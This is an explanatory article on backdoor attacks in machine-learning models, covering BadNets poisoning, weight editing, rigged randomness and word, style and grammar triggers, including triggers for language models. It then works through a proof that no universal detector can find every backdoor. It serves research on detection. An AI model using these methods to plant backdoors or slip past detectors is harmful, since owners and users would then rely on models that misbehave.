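# No-free-lunch results for backdoor detection: why no detector works against every kind of backdoor

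## What a backdoor is and what a detector is asked to do

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern or meets a particular condition, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects. Backdoor detection is the attempt to find such behaviour, or traces of its planting, before it does harm. The first demonstrations date from 2017 and were motivated by commercial as well as technical concerns. Training a large model takes more computing power than most organisations have, so they rent the training from a cloud provider or download a model that someone else has trained, and in both cases they don't observe the training themselves.

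### A stop sign with a sticker

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built a classifier of US traffic signs that labels ordinary stop signs correctly but usually labels a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. The classifier is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training typically starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the network's answers match the labels people gave a set of example pictures.

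Gu and colleagues used 8,612 photographs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the photographs, pasted a picture about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit", and added the altered copies to the dataset. They then trained the network without changing its architecture. They did this with three triggers: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower.

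| Trigger planted | Average accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy, clean speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A customer who had ordered this network would test it on clean photographs that the trainer had never seen, and would accept it if it scored well enough. Its average accuracy would give the customer little reason to reject it. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell in all three backdoored models, by as much as twelve points, which might have made a customer who checked each class suspicious, but weak classes are also common in models without backdoors. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with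 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the trigger can work on a physical sign, but not how often it does.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes two aims of the attacker. The first is effectiveness, which means that the model responds to the trigger. The second is imperceptibility, which means that the model's performance on clean inputs stays about the same. Imperceptibility makes detection hard because ordinary accuracy tests use clean inputs.

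A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker deliberately puts into a model and knows how to trigger. An adversarial example instead exploits a weakness that honest training left by accident. To make one, the attacker adjusts an input, often by amounts too small to see, until the model gets it wrong.

### Ways in

Poisoning, the method used in *BadNets*, means altering part of the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues give 1% as a typical share, and cite attacks on web-scale datasets that needed only about a hundred examples. The attack is easier if the attacker can also change the labels. If someone else labels the data, the attacker can still alter images that already belong to the target class. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls this a clean-label attack and notes that it typically requires more poisoned examples.

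A dishonest trainer can also change the settings of the learning algorithm or even write the weights by hand. Gu and colleagues allowed for both, though they mainly relied on poisoning. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) edited the weights of a finished network directly to build a path from the trigger to the answer they wanted, without needing the training data. On four image tasks, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time, and accuracy fell by roughly three points.

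Training also uses random numbers, for example to set the starting weights, and a trainer can rig them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a trainer who runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. For certain learning methods, this hides the backdoor from any efficient test if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. NIST lists a cruder attack on randomness, Dropout Attack, which interferes with the step in training that switches off parts of the network at random. It lowers accuracy on chosen classes, but it isn't a backdoor because it plants no trigger.

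A backdoor can also be hidden in a network's architecture. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes backdoors that are built into the design of a network's components, regardless of the data or the weights.

How a backdoor is inserted determines what evidence is available to a defender. Doctored photographs remain in the training set, where anyone with access can inspect them, but editing weights or rigging random numbers leaves no trace there.

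### What can serve as a trigger

The sticker is a patch trigger, a compact pattern in one part of the picture. Even this simple kind of trigger has many variants. The TrojAI test models that Reese and colleagues describe used coloured polygons, some of which changed the model's answer only if they appeared on one class of object, in one part of the image, or in one colour.

Other triggers cover the whole image. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) blended a faint pattern into photographs of faces. With a blending ratio of 0.2, each pixel of the poisoned picture is one fifth pattern and four fifths photograph. When the pattern was random, 115 such pictures in the training set were enough for the trigger to succeed more than 97% of the time. TrojAI used colour filters, such as a sepia tone over the entire image, which cause trouble for any detector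 designed to find a compact patch. Some triggers add no pattern at all. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes one that bends the picture slightly, as if the camera had moved, which people tend not to notice. Other triggers change with the input, so two triggered pictures need not share any fixed pattern.

In text, the nearest thing to a sticker is a word or phrase, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", one of TrojAI's triggers. Reese and colleagues explain that an odd string of words rarely appears by chance but is easy for a reader to notice, while a common idiom goes unnoticed but may activate the backdoor when an innocent user happens to type it. A trigger can also be grammatical. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) covers attacks that rewrite sentences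 into a rare tense.

A trigger based on writing style gives a filter even less to search for. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows one question about databases with several different triggers. The word trigger is a stray "cf" at the front, and the sentence trigger is "I watched this 3D movie" added at the end. The style version is reworded in the style of the King James Bible to ask how to portray "the bond betwixt two or more entities". A filter can search for "cf", but the style trigger is the style of the whole sentence, and another sentence in the same style might share almost no words with it.

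### Three places to look

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the finished model, or in an input to the deployed model. Guo and colleagues sort defences along these lines, and the tasks differ mostly in what information the defender has.

Someone who trains a model on data from elsewhere can inspect that data for tampering. This defender has the full dataset, including any poisoned examples, and checks whether someone has altered individual examples or the dataset as a whole. In the *BadNets* case, the defender would look through several thousand photographs, where a stop sign labelled "speed limit" ought to stand out. A customer who outsources the training cannot rely on this inspection, because the trainer may have used a different dataset from the one they provide for inspection.

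Model detection starts later, when the defender has a finished model and must decide whether it contains a backdoor. The training data has often stayed with the supplier. Reese and colleagues say TrojAI concentrated on finished models for this reason, since organisations take them from vendors and open repositories with little or no view of how they were trained. Besides the model, the defender usually has a small set of clean examples from an independent source. A defender with white-box access can read the weights and observe the activity inside the network, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. In either case the defender isn't told the trigger, so a defender with the traffic-sign network has the weights and some clean photographs of signs, but no reason to think that yellow squares matter.

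In input detection, the defender tries to determine whether one particular input activates a backdoor. The defender has the model, the small clean set and the input, which contains the trigger if an attack is under way. Having the input is an advantage over model detection, but the time to decide is limited. Guo and colleagues point out that a detector in a self-driving car has to decide quickly enough for the car to act on the answer.

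### Telling two sources apart

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) formulates model detection and input detection as hypothesis tests. A hypothesis test is a rule for choosing between two explanations of where some data came from, here "clean" and "backdoored". The rule can wrongly flag a clean model (a false positive) or pass a backdoored one (a miss). The rates of these two errors have to be considered together, because a detector can bring either one to zero by flagging everything or nothing.

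Pichler and colleagues therefore combine the false positive rate and the miss rate into a single error probability. They suppose that a fair coin decides whether the detector receives a clean or a backdoored case, and define the error probability as the chance that the detector answers wrongly, which is the average of the two rates. A detector that guesses at random has an error probability of one half, as does one that flags every case.

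The lowest possible error depends on how different the two sources are. Suppose one die is fair and another is loaded so that it lands on six half the time and on each other face one time in ten. Someone picks a die by tossing a coin, rolls it once and shows the result to a player, who guesses which die it was. The player does best by answering "loaded" on a six and "fair" on anything else. The false positive rate is then 1/6, because the fair die lands on six one time in six, and the miss rate is 1/2, because the loaded die lands on another face half the time. The two dice are equally likely to be picked, so the lowest possible error is the average of these rates, 1/3.

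Total variation distance (TV) measures the difference between the dice directly. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. For the dice the event "six" has the widest gap, 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, and no other event or combination of faces beats it. An exact rule connects this distance to the error of the best possible test between two known distributions P and Q:

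$$\text{lowest error probability} = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

With a distance of 1/3, the formula gives 1/2 − 1/6, which is again 1/3. The player could only guess if the distance between the two dice were 0, and could identify the die from a single roll if it were 1.

More rolls make errors less likely. After two rolls, the best rule is to answer "loaded" if either is a six, and the error probability falls to 5/18, about 28%. After ten, the best rule is to answer "loaded" if there are four or more sixes, and the error probability is about 12%. In backdoor detection, the training examples correspond to the rolls, and a defender who has only the finished model sees them only indirectly, through their effect on the model.

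### One detector for every attacker

The player in this game knew how the die was loaded. Suppose instead that the weight favours two, and six comes up one time in ten. The rule "six means loaded" still gives a false positive one time in six, and it now misses the loaded die nine times in ten. Its error probability for a single roll is 53%, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

Detectors for a known backdoor are just as easy to write, and just as narrow. A defender who suspects the yellow square can paste one onto fifty clean stop signs and check whether the network classifies them as speed-limit signs. This test would catch the yellow-square backdoor but most likely miss the flower one. It is the simplest kind of adversary-aware detector, because it relies on an assumption about the backdoor. The assumption can be looser, such as that the trigger is small or stays in one place, and it can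 be implicit in the method.

A universal detector makes no assumption about the attacker. Pichler and colleagues, who also call such a detector "adversary-unaware", require it to withstand attacks designed specifically to fool it. They rule out security by obscurity, meaning a defence that works only while its method stays secret. The defender therefore commits to one detector, and the attacker studies it before choosing the backdoor. It isn't enough for each backdoor to have some detector that would find it, as the yellow-square test finds its own target, because the defender must use the same detector against all of them.

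Learning theory has addressed this kind of demand before, in "no free lunch" theorems about learners that assume nothing about their problem. Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the labels of six. The other two can be labeled in four ways. If all four are equally likely, then whatever the learner predicts, it gets one of the two right on average, the same as guessing. A learner can do better only by making an assumption, such as that similar inputs tend to have the same label, and it does worse wherever the assumption is false. Practical machine learning succeeds because such assumptions are often true of real data. Pichler and colleagues borrowed the name for their theorem that universal backdoor detection is impossible.

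A patient player can detect a loaded die without knowing how it was weighted, because over enough rolls any loading will show in how often some face comes up. Can a defender likewise detect every backdoor in a model trained on photographs or text while assuming nothing about the attacker? If not, which assumptions make detection work, and how well do they hold against an attacker who knows them?

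## The statistical proof that universal detection is impossible

No defender can detect every backdoor in a model trained on photographs or text without assuming something about the attacker. *On the Limitation of Backdoor Detection Methods*, by Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, presented a first version of this result at a workshop in December 2023. The full version followed in 2024 at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. Repeated rolls can reveal a loaded die because it has only six faces, so each soon comes up many times. Photographs have so many possible values that two examples in a training set almost never coincide, and an attacker can use this to hide.

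### The detection game in symbols

The alphabet is the set of all possible data points, labels included, and |X| is its size. For a die, |X| is 6. For 28-by-28-pixel grey pictures with 256 shades, it is 256^784 before counting labels.

Clean data points come from a distribution P₀, and each example in a clean training set is an independent draw from it. The attacker has a second distribution, P_b, which produces the backdoored examples, such as stop signs with a yellow square and the label "speed limit". The attacker replaces each training example with a draw from P_b with probability γ and otherwise leaves it alone. A poisoned training set therefore consists of N independent draws from a mixture:

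$$P_1 = \gamma P_b + (1-\gamma) P_0$$

If γ is 0.01 and N is 10,000, about 100 of the examples come from the attacker.

As before, a fair coin J decides whether the case is clean (J = 0) or backdoored (J = 1). The defender receives the trained weights and some extra clean examples, which the attacker has never had access to, and answers 0 or 1. In this notation, the error probability of a detector g against a particular pair of distributions is

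$$R(g; P_0, P_b) = \Pr\{g \neq J\} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{false positive rate}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{miss rate})$$

Pichler and colleagues say that a detector achieves error α if R is at most α for every pair (P₀, P_b) in a set of allowed pairs. Such a detector is universal within that set. Because R is the average of two rates, neither rate can exceed 2α. A detector with α = 0.1 flags at most 20% of clean models and misses at most 20% of backdoored ones. The definition thus covers false positives, which Pichler and colleagues criticize most published evaluations for leaving out.

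### Four defenders with more and more information

It is hard to prove anything directly about what a defender can learn from a network's weights, so Pichler and colleagues consider hypothetical defenders who have more information.

| Type | What the defender has | Nearest familiar task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The trained weights and some clean examples | Model detection |
| 1 | The training data and some clean examples | Inspecting a dataset for tampering |
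| 2 | The training data and the exact clean distribution P₀ | Out-of-distribution detection |
| 3 | The training data, P₀ and the backdoor distribution P_b | Telling two known dice apart |

Each defender in the table can imitate the one in the row above. A defender who has the training data can run the training algorithm on it and get weights like those a customer would receive. A defender who knows P₀ exactly can draw any number of clean examples from it, and one who also knows P_b can ignore that extra knowledge.

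A defender who has the data and knows P₀ can therefore achieve any guarantee that a customer with only the weights could. If that defender cannot do better than guessing, neither can the customer. Processing data cannot increase the total variation distance between two possible sources, a general principle called the data processing inequality (Canonne, 2024, *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*). Training processes the data into weights, so it can destroy evidence of poisoning but cannot create any.

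A detection method that works on the training data may fail for a customer who has only the model's weights, if training has removed the evidence the method relies on.

### A defender who knows the attack

If the defender knows both P₀ and P_b, model detection is the dice game again, with a whole training set in place of a single roll. Lemma 1 in the work of Pichler and colleagues gives the limits on this defender's error:

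$$R \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0^N, P_1^N) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_b)$$

Here P₀ᴺ is the distribution of a clean training set of N examples, and P₁ᴺ is the distribution of a poisoned one. The first limit is the same as the one for telling two known dice apart. The best test reaches it by labeling the data "backdoored" whenever the data is at least as probable under P₁ as under P₀.

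The second limit is weaker but easier to compute, and it follows from two facts. First, mixing backdoored data with clean data shrinks its distance from P₀ in proportion, so TV(P₀, P₁) equals γ times TV(P₀, P_b). Second, the distance between two sets of N independent draws is at most N times the distance between single draws.

Suppose that clean data could never produce any of the backdoored examples, so that TV(P₀, P_b) is 1, and that the attacker poisons 1% of the data. With ten training examples, by the lemma, the error is at least 0.45. The exact figure is 0.452, because the defender can detect the attack only if at least one of the ten examples is poisoned, which happens less than 10% of the time. With 1,000 examples, the chance that none is poisoned is about 0.00004, and the defender is almost always right.

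The clean and backdoored distributions have to differ by some minimum amount. Requiring only that they be different is too weak. Pichler and colleagues give an example in which the clean distribution P₀ is uniform over the whole numbers from 0 to K and the backdoored distribution P_b is uniform over those from 1 to K. The distance between them is 1/(K+1), which the attacker can make as small as they like by choosing a large K. Even a defender who knows both distributions can then do little better than guess.

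To exclude such cases, they require

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_b) \geq 1 - \beta$$

for some small β. This is generous to the defender. With β = 0.01, someone who knew both distributions could tell a single clean example from a single backdoored one with an error of at most half a per cent. The difficulty for a universal detector is therefore not that the backdoored examples look almost like clean ones. The defender doesn't know which examples to look for.

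### The attacker's secret list

In Theorem 1, Pichler and colleagues consider a defender who has the training data and knows P₀ exactly, but doesn't know P_b. They prove that this defender cannot guarantee an error below one half if the alphabet is infinite. If the alphabet is finite, guaranteeing a lower error requires a number of training examples that grows roughly as the square root of the alphabet's size, |X|.

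The proof starts with the simplest clean distribution, in which all |X| points are equally likely. The attacker draws a secret list of m points at random, where m is β|X| rounded down to a whole number. The same point may appear on the list more than once. To make a backdoored example, the attacker picks an entry from the list at random.

This attack meets the distance condition. A backdoored example is always on the list, while a clean example is on it with probability at most β, because the list contains at most a fraction β of the alphabet. The two probabilities therefore differ by at least 1 − β.

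We first assume that the attacker poisons every example. To a defender who doesn't have the list, the first example is a random entry from a random list, which is a random point of the alphabet. So is the second, if it comes from a different entry. As long as no two examples come from the same entry, the poisoned training set is a series of independent, uniformly random points, just like a clean one. The two distributions are then identical, so no test can separate them.

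The defender's only hope is that the attacker has used some entry twice. The chance of this is the subject of the birthday problem. Among 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, even though there are 365 days to choose from, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Here the entries on the list correspond to the days, and the training examples to the people. The chance that all N examples come from different entries is

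$$\Pr(\text{no reuse}) = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{m}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{2}{m}\right)\cdots\left(1-\tfrac{N-1}{m}\right) \;\geq\; \left(1-\tfrac{N}{m}\right)^{N} \;\geq\; \exp\!\left(\frac{-N^2}{m-N}\right)$$

The first inequality holds because every factor is at least 1 − N/m. The second follows from the standard bound log(1+x) ≥ x/(1+x), with x = −N/m.

To turn this into an error probability, let f be the detector's false positive rate. When the attacker reuses no entry, poisoned data looks exactly like clean data, so the detector flags it with the same probability f. When there is a reuse, assume in the detector's favour that it always answers correctly. It then catches poisoned data with a probability of at most f plus the chance of a reuse. The miss rate is at least 1 − f − Pr(reuse), and averaging it with the false positive rate makes f cancel:

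$$R \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(f + 1 - f - \Pr(\text{reuse})\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(\text{no reuse}) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\!\left(\frac{-N^2}{m-N}\right)$$

A detector that rarely gives false alarms pays for it in misses, and one that rarely misses pays in false alarms.

This error is an average over all the lists the attacker might have drawn, so at least one list must produce an error at least that large. An attacker who has studied the detector can use that list. Another detector would have a different bad list. As with the yellow square, a defender who knew the list could easily test for it by checking whether suspiciously many examples are on it.

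For an infinite alphabet, the attacker can spread the clean data over more and more points while N stays fixed. The list grows in proportion, the chance of a reuse falls toward zero, and the lower limit on the error rises toward one half. This requires β to be above zero, because if β were exactly zero, clean and backdoored data would never overlap, and a defender who knew P₀ could flag any point that P₀ cannot produce. Canonne describes the same obstacle in statistics generally, where testing whether a source of continuous data matches a given distribution is impossible without further assumptions. He traces this result to work by Le Cam in 1973.

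The proof does not depend on how many extra clean examples the defender has. Even a defender who knows P₀ exactly, which is equivalent to having unlimited clean data, fails, so collecting more clean data cannot make universal detection possible. Pichler and colleagues also give an explicit attack on one family of detectors for two-dimensional data.

### Worked example with a million possible points

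If the alphabet has 1,000,000 points and β is 0.01, the attacker's list has 10,000 entries. The table gives the lowest error a universal detector could guarantee in this case, calculated first from the exponential formula and then from the exact chance that no entry is reused when the attacker poisons everything.

| Training examples (N) | Lowest error, exponential formula | Lowest error, exact birthday calculation |
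|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.495 | 0.498 |
| 50 | 0.389 | 0.442 |
| 100 | 0.182 | 0.304 |
| 300 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

The exponential formula is convenient but loose. With 100 examples, the exact calculation shows that even the best detector errs at least 30% of the time. A very simple detector comes close to this limit against the secret-list attacker by answering "backdoored" if any point appears twice in the training set. A repeat appears in about 39% of the poisoned sets and only 0.5% of the clean ones, so this detector errs about 31% of the time.

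At 300 examples, the lower bound on the detector's error is low only because the attacker has poisoned all 300. Only the poisoned examples, about γN of them, come from the list, so the bound for an attacker who poisons fewer of them is much higher than either column suggests. If the attacker poisons a tenth of the 300 examples, about thirty come from the list, the chance that two of them share an entry is about 4%, and the error is at least 0.478. At 1%, which Khaddaj and colleagues give as a typical poisoning share, about three examples come from the list, and the error is at least 0.4998.

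Theorem 1 holds for every poisoning share γ, but γ doesn't appear in its formula. When γ is small, the formula is therefore far too optimistic about how many examples the defender needs. A rough correction is to replace N with γN, so an attacker who poisons 1% of the data forces the defender to collect at least a hundred times as many examples as the original formula implies.

### How much data real alphabets would require

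Solving the error bound for N gives the smallest training set with which a universal detector could achieve error α:

$$N \;\geq\; \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4} + (\beta|X| - 1)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

For a large alphabet, this is roughly the square root of β|X| ln(1/2α). In the example with a million points, an error of 10% requires at least 127 training examples, and an alphabet four times as large would require about twice as many.

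Pichler and colleagues evaluated the formula for eight well-known datasets, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.001. For images, they counted every possible combination of pixel values. For tables of records, they multiplied the numbers of possible values in each column.

| Dataset | Contents | Alphabet size | Training examples required, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | Traffic signs | 256^307,200 | 10^369,904 |
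| ImageNet | Photographs | 256^150,528 | 10^181,252 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs | 256^3,072 | 10^3,697 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in grey | 256^784 | 10^942 |
| MNIST, black and white | The same digits in two shades | 2^784 | 10^116 |
| Adult | Census records | 10^21.86 | 10^9 |
| Heart Disease | Patient records | 10^13.51 | 10^5 |
| Iris | Flower measurements | 10^6.35 | 10 (about 60 when worked out) |

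MNIST has 70,000 pictures, far fewer than the required 10^942, which rules out universal detection. The choice of β hardly matters. 70,000 pictures would satisfy the formula only if β were smaller than 10^−1878, which would mean that clean and backdoored pictures practically never coincide. However, the alphabet sizes include every arrangement of pixels, and nearly all of these look like static rather than digits or road signs.

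The tabular datasets have much smaller alphabets, but most are still too large for the number of records. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) has 48,842 records, but the formula requires more than 20,000 times as many.

Iris is the one clear exception. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists 150 flowers, fifty from each of three species. According to OpenML, another public library of datasets, the four measurements take 35, 23, 43 and 22 different values. Multiplying these four numbers by the three species gives an alphabet of 2,284,590 points, for which the formula gives a minimum of about 60 examples. Iris has 150, so Theorem 1 doesn't rule out a universal detector with an error of 10%.

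It doesn't establish that one exists, either. If the attacker poisoned only a tenth of the flowers, about fifteen examples would come from a list of 2,284 entries. The birthday calculation would then give an error of at least 0.475, even for this small dataset.

### When a universal detector does exist

A defender can succeed without any knowledge of the attack if the alphabet is small enough. For example, suppose a player must decide whether a die is fair or loaded in some unknown way, where a loaded die is at a total variation distance of at least 1/3 from a fair one. The player rolls the die many times and measures the distance between the observed frequencies of the faces and the fair die's probability of 1/6 for each face. The player answers "loaded" if this distance is at least 1/6, half the minimum distance for a loaded die.

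Theorem 2 by Pichler and colleagues is the general form of this method. The defender, who has the training data and knows P₀, compares the observed frequency of every point in the alphabet with its probability under P₀, and answers "backdoored" if the total variation distance is at least γ(1−β)/2. This detector achieves error α whenever

$$\alpha > 2|X| \exp\!\left(-\frac{2N\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2}{|X|^2}\right)$$

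For the die, this guarantees an error of at most 10% after 776 rolls, however it is loaded. A player who knew that the loading favoured six had an error of 12% after only ten rolls.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. For any single point, the chance of a gap of t or more after N draws is at most 2·exp(−2Nt²). The chance of such a gap at one or more of the |X| points is at most |X| times this bound. If no point has such a gap, the observed distribution lies within t|X|/2 of the true one. Setting t to γ(1−β)/|X| makes this margin equal to the detector's threshold. Clean data then stays below the threshold, and poisoned data stays above it because its true distribution is at least twice the threshold away from P₀.

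The price of covering every point separately is enormous. Solved for N, the condition is

$$N > \frac{|X|^2 \ln(2|X|/\alpha)}{2\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2}$$

For the alphabet of a million points, with β = 0.01, an error of 10% and every example poisoned, this comes to about 8.6 trillion training examples. The lower limit from Theorem 1 was 127. The theorems leave open whether a universal detector exists for training sets between these two sizes.

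Theorem 2 also applies only to a defender who has the training data. The earlier argument extends impossibility results from this defender to a customer who has only the weights, but it does not extend possibility results, so the theorem gives that customer no guarantee even for tiny alphabets.

### Closing the gap with identity testing

Statisticians and computer scientists have studied nearly the same problem under the name identity testing. A tester receives samples from an unknown distribution and a complete description of a reference distribution, and must decide whether the two distributions are equal or at least ε apart in total variation distance. A defender who knows P₀ faces this task with ε = γ(1−β), the smallest distance between the distributions of clean and poisoned training data.

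Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability*, determined how many samples this takes, up to a constant factor:

$$N \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\sqrt{|X|\ln(1/\delta)} + \ln(1/\delta)\right)$$

Here δ is the highest error allowed, whether the source is clean or not. This many samples are enough for any reference distribution, and no tester can work with substantially fewer if it must handle every source at distance ε. The number of samples needed therefore grows as the square root of |X|, as in Theorem 1, not as its square. For the alphabet of a million points with everything poisoned and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 1,500 examples times a constant, which is much closer to 127 than to 8.6 trillion.

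For uniform clean data, the optimal test uses the same measurement as Theorem 2, the distance between the observed frequencies and the known distribution, but with a different threshold. Suppose the defender has 1,000 training examples from the million-point alphabet. At most 1,000 points then have observed frequencies above zero, so the distance from the uniform distribution is at least 0.999 even if the data is clean. The threshold in Theorem 2 is 0.495 here, so that theorem's detector would flag every clean dataset.

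Diakonikolas and colleagues note that this had led people to assume the measurement was useless for small samples. They solve this by setting the threshold just above the value that clean data typically gives. In the example, clean data gives about 0.99900, while data from the secret list gives about 0.99905. The difference is tiny but reliable, because it comes from repeated points. About 48 of the 1,000 poisoned examples repeat an earlier one, whereas a clean set contains half a repeat on average.

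Counting repeats directly works just as well. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) proves that a test based on the number of matching pairs of samples needs only on the order of √|X|/ε² samples when the reference distribution is uniform. The repeats that reveal the attacker in the proof of Theorem 1 are therefore the best evidence available in general, up to a constant factor in the number of samples.

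The birthday argument predates its use on backdoors. Onak (2009), in *Testing Distribution Identity Efficiently*, already calls it well known that distinguishing a uniform distribution from one that is uniform on a random half of the points takes on the order of √|X| samples. In the notation of Theorem 1, this is the case where β = 1/2 and γ = 1. Pichler and colleagues linked the argument to backdoors through the series of defenders that leads from the training data to the weights.

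Because ε is proportional to the poisoned share γ, the number of samples sufficient for identity testing grows as 1/γ² as that share shrinks. When 1% of the data is poisoned, that number is ten thousand times as large as when all of it is poisoned, or on the order of ten million examples for the million-point alphabet.

A defender who has clean examples but doesn't know P₀ exactly needs even more data. This problem is called closeness testing, because both sources are unknown and must be compared through samples. According to Canonne, the number of samples required grows as |X|^(2/3) when ε is fixed. For a million points, |X|^(2/3) is 10,000, while the square root of |X| is 1,000.

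None of these improvements makes universal detection feasible for images. The square root of MNIST's alphabet size is about 10^944, and even for the Adult census records it is about 85 billion.

### The same limit for a single input

In input detection, the defender also sees the input that has just arrived. Pichler and colleagues consider three situations: a clean model with a clean input, a backdoored model with a clean input, and a backdoored model with a triggered input. They leave out triggered inputs to clean models, which have no backdoor to activate. The detector should output 1 only if the model is backdoored and the input contains the trigger.

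Let r be the probability of the first situation or of the third, whichever is smaller. A corollary to Theorem 1 states that for an infinite alphabet, no detector can guarantee an error below r, even with access to the training data, P₀ and the input itself. If the three situations are equally likely, r is one third. Always answering "clean", without looking at the evidence, is also wrong one third of the time, so no universal detector can guarantee a lower error than that. The same is true whenever triggered inputs are no more common than clean inputs to clean models. If attacks are very rare, r is very small, but a low error is then little evidence that a detector works, since always answering "clean" achieves it too.

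The proof turns an input detector into a model detector. Suppose that someone had a good universal input detector, and wanted to know whether a set of N + 1 examples was entirely clean or entirely poisoned. They could set one example aside and present it to the detector as the suspicious input, with the other N as the training data. (If the detector expects only a share γ of poisoned data, they can mix in clean examples drawn from P₀.) Its answer would settle whether the whole set was poisoned, with an error of at most α/(2r). Theorem 1 limits how small that error can be, and so

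$$\alpha \;\geq\; r \exp\!\left(\frac{-(N+1)^2}{m-N-1}\right)$$

With the million-point alphabet, a list of 10,000 entries, fifty training examples and r = 1/3, no input detector can guarantee an error below 26%. Always answering "clean" gives an error of 33%.

The extra input helps so little because a triggered input looks like any other random point to this defender. The defender can distinguish it only if the attacker has already used the same list entry in the training data. If 1% of 300 training examples are poisoned, the chance of that is about 3 in 10,000.

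## What the proof assumes and which assumptions escape it

Theorem 1 holds for every attack whose examples come from a distribution far enough from the clean one. The definition it uses doesn't require the trained model to misbehave, and the attack in the proof probably wouldn't make it do so.

### A backdoor that does nothing

The attacker draws the secret list at random from the clean data, labels included. If clean stop signs have the label "stop", so do the stop signs on the list, and a network trained on the list learns correct answers from fewer distinct pictures. Someone who collected 10,000 clean photographs and filled a training set by picking from them at random, with repeats, would be doing the same thing as the attacker in the proof. A detector that judged this training set clean would count as having missed a backdoor, although the customer would lose nothing.

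Pichler and colleagues prove that no detector can reliably tell whether training data came from the clean source or from some other source. Harmful backdoors account for only some of those other sources, so a detector for harmful backdoors could still exist. They don't discuss this limit on their result.

An attacker can also do harm just by choosing among genuine, correctly labeled examples. If they chose speed-limit signs that happen to have something yellow stuck to them, the network might learn to associate yellow with speed limits. The proof relies on the list of examples being random, so it doesn't cover this attack.

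### Wrong labels give the attacker away

The poisoned photographs in *BadNets* showed stop signs but were labelled "speed limit". Suppose that every possible picture has one correct label. The defender in Theorem 1 knows the clean distribution P₀ exactly, including the labels, so it can look up the correct label of each training picture and report any mismatch. This defender never raises a false alarm, and it misses an attack only if the training set contains no poisoned examples. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't rule out detecting mislabelled poison when the defender knows P₀.

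Real defenders have no such table of correct labels, and they wouldn't need the network if they did. Backdoors that rely on wrong labels are hard to detect because the defender doesn't know P₀. Pichler and colleagues don't treat this case separately, but a small calculation shows how hard detection can be.

Suppose each of 500,000 pictures gets one of two labels by coin toss. The defender has 100 training examples and 100 clean ones, and must detect whether an attacker has reversed every training label. Unless some picture appears in both sets, the training labels look like coin tosses either way. There are 10,000 pairs of one training picture and one clean picture, and each pair matches with a probability of 1 in 500,000, so the sets share a picture only about 2% of the time. Otherwise the detector can only guess, so even the best possible detector has an error probability of 49%.

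Randomly assigned labels are the worst case, since no network could learn to predict them. Real labels follow patterns, so a defender with a reasonably good classifier from another source can use it to check whether the labels look right. This check doesn't work against clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned example has a correct label.

### Photographs instead of static

The proof assumes that all points of the alphabet are equally likely, so nearly every "clean" picture is random noise. The same steps work for any clean distribution in which no single exact picture is common, so the result can also apply to photographs.

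Suppose no picture has probability above q. The attacker draws a list of m pictures from the clean distribution. A clean picture is on the list with probability at most mq, so the distance between clean and backdoored examples is at least 1 − mq. The birthday argument then applies with 1/q in place of the alphabet size.

If the most common exact photograph had a probability of 10^−20 and β were 0.001, the list could have 10^17 entries. A universal detector would then need about 400 million training examples to reach an error of 10%, even if the attacker poisoned all of them. That is far fewer examples than it would need for whole pixel alphabets, but far more than most image datasets contain.

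### An attack that one direction cannot reveal

An attack that defeats one detector may fail against another, as an example by Pichler and colleagues illustrates.

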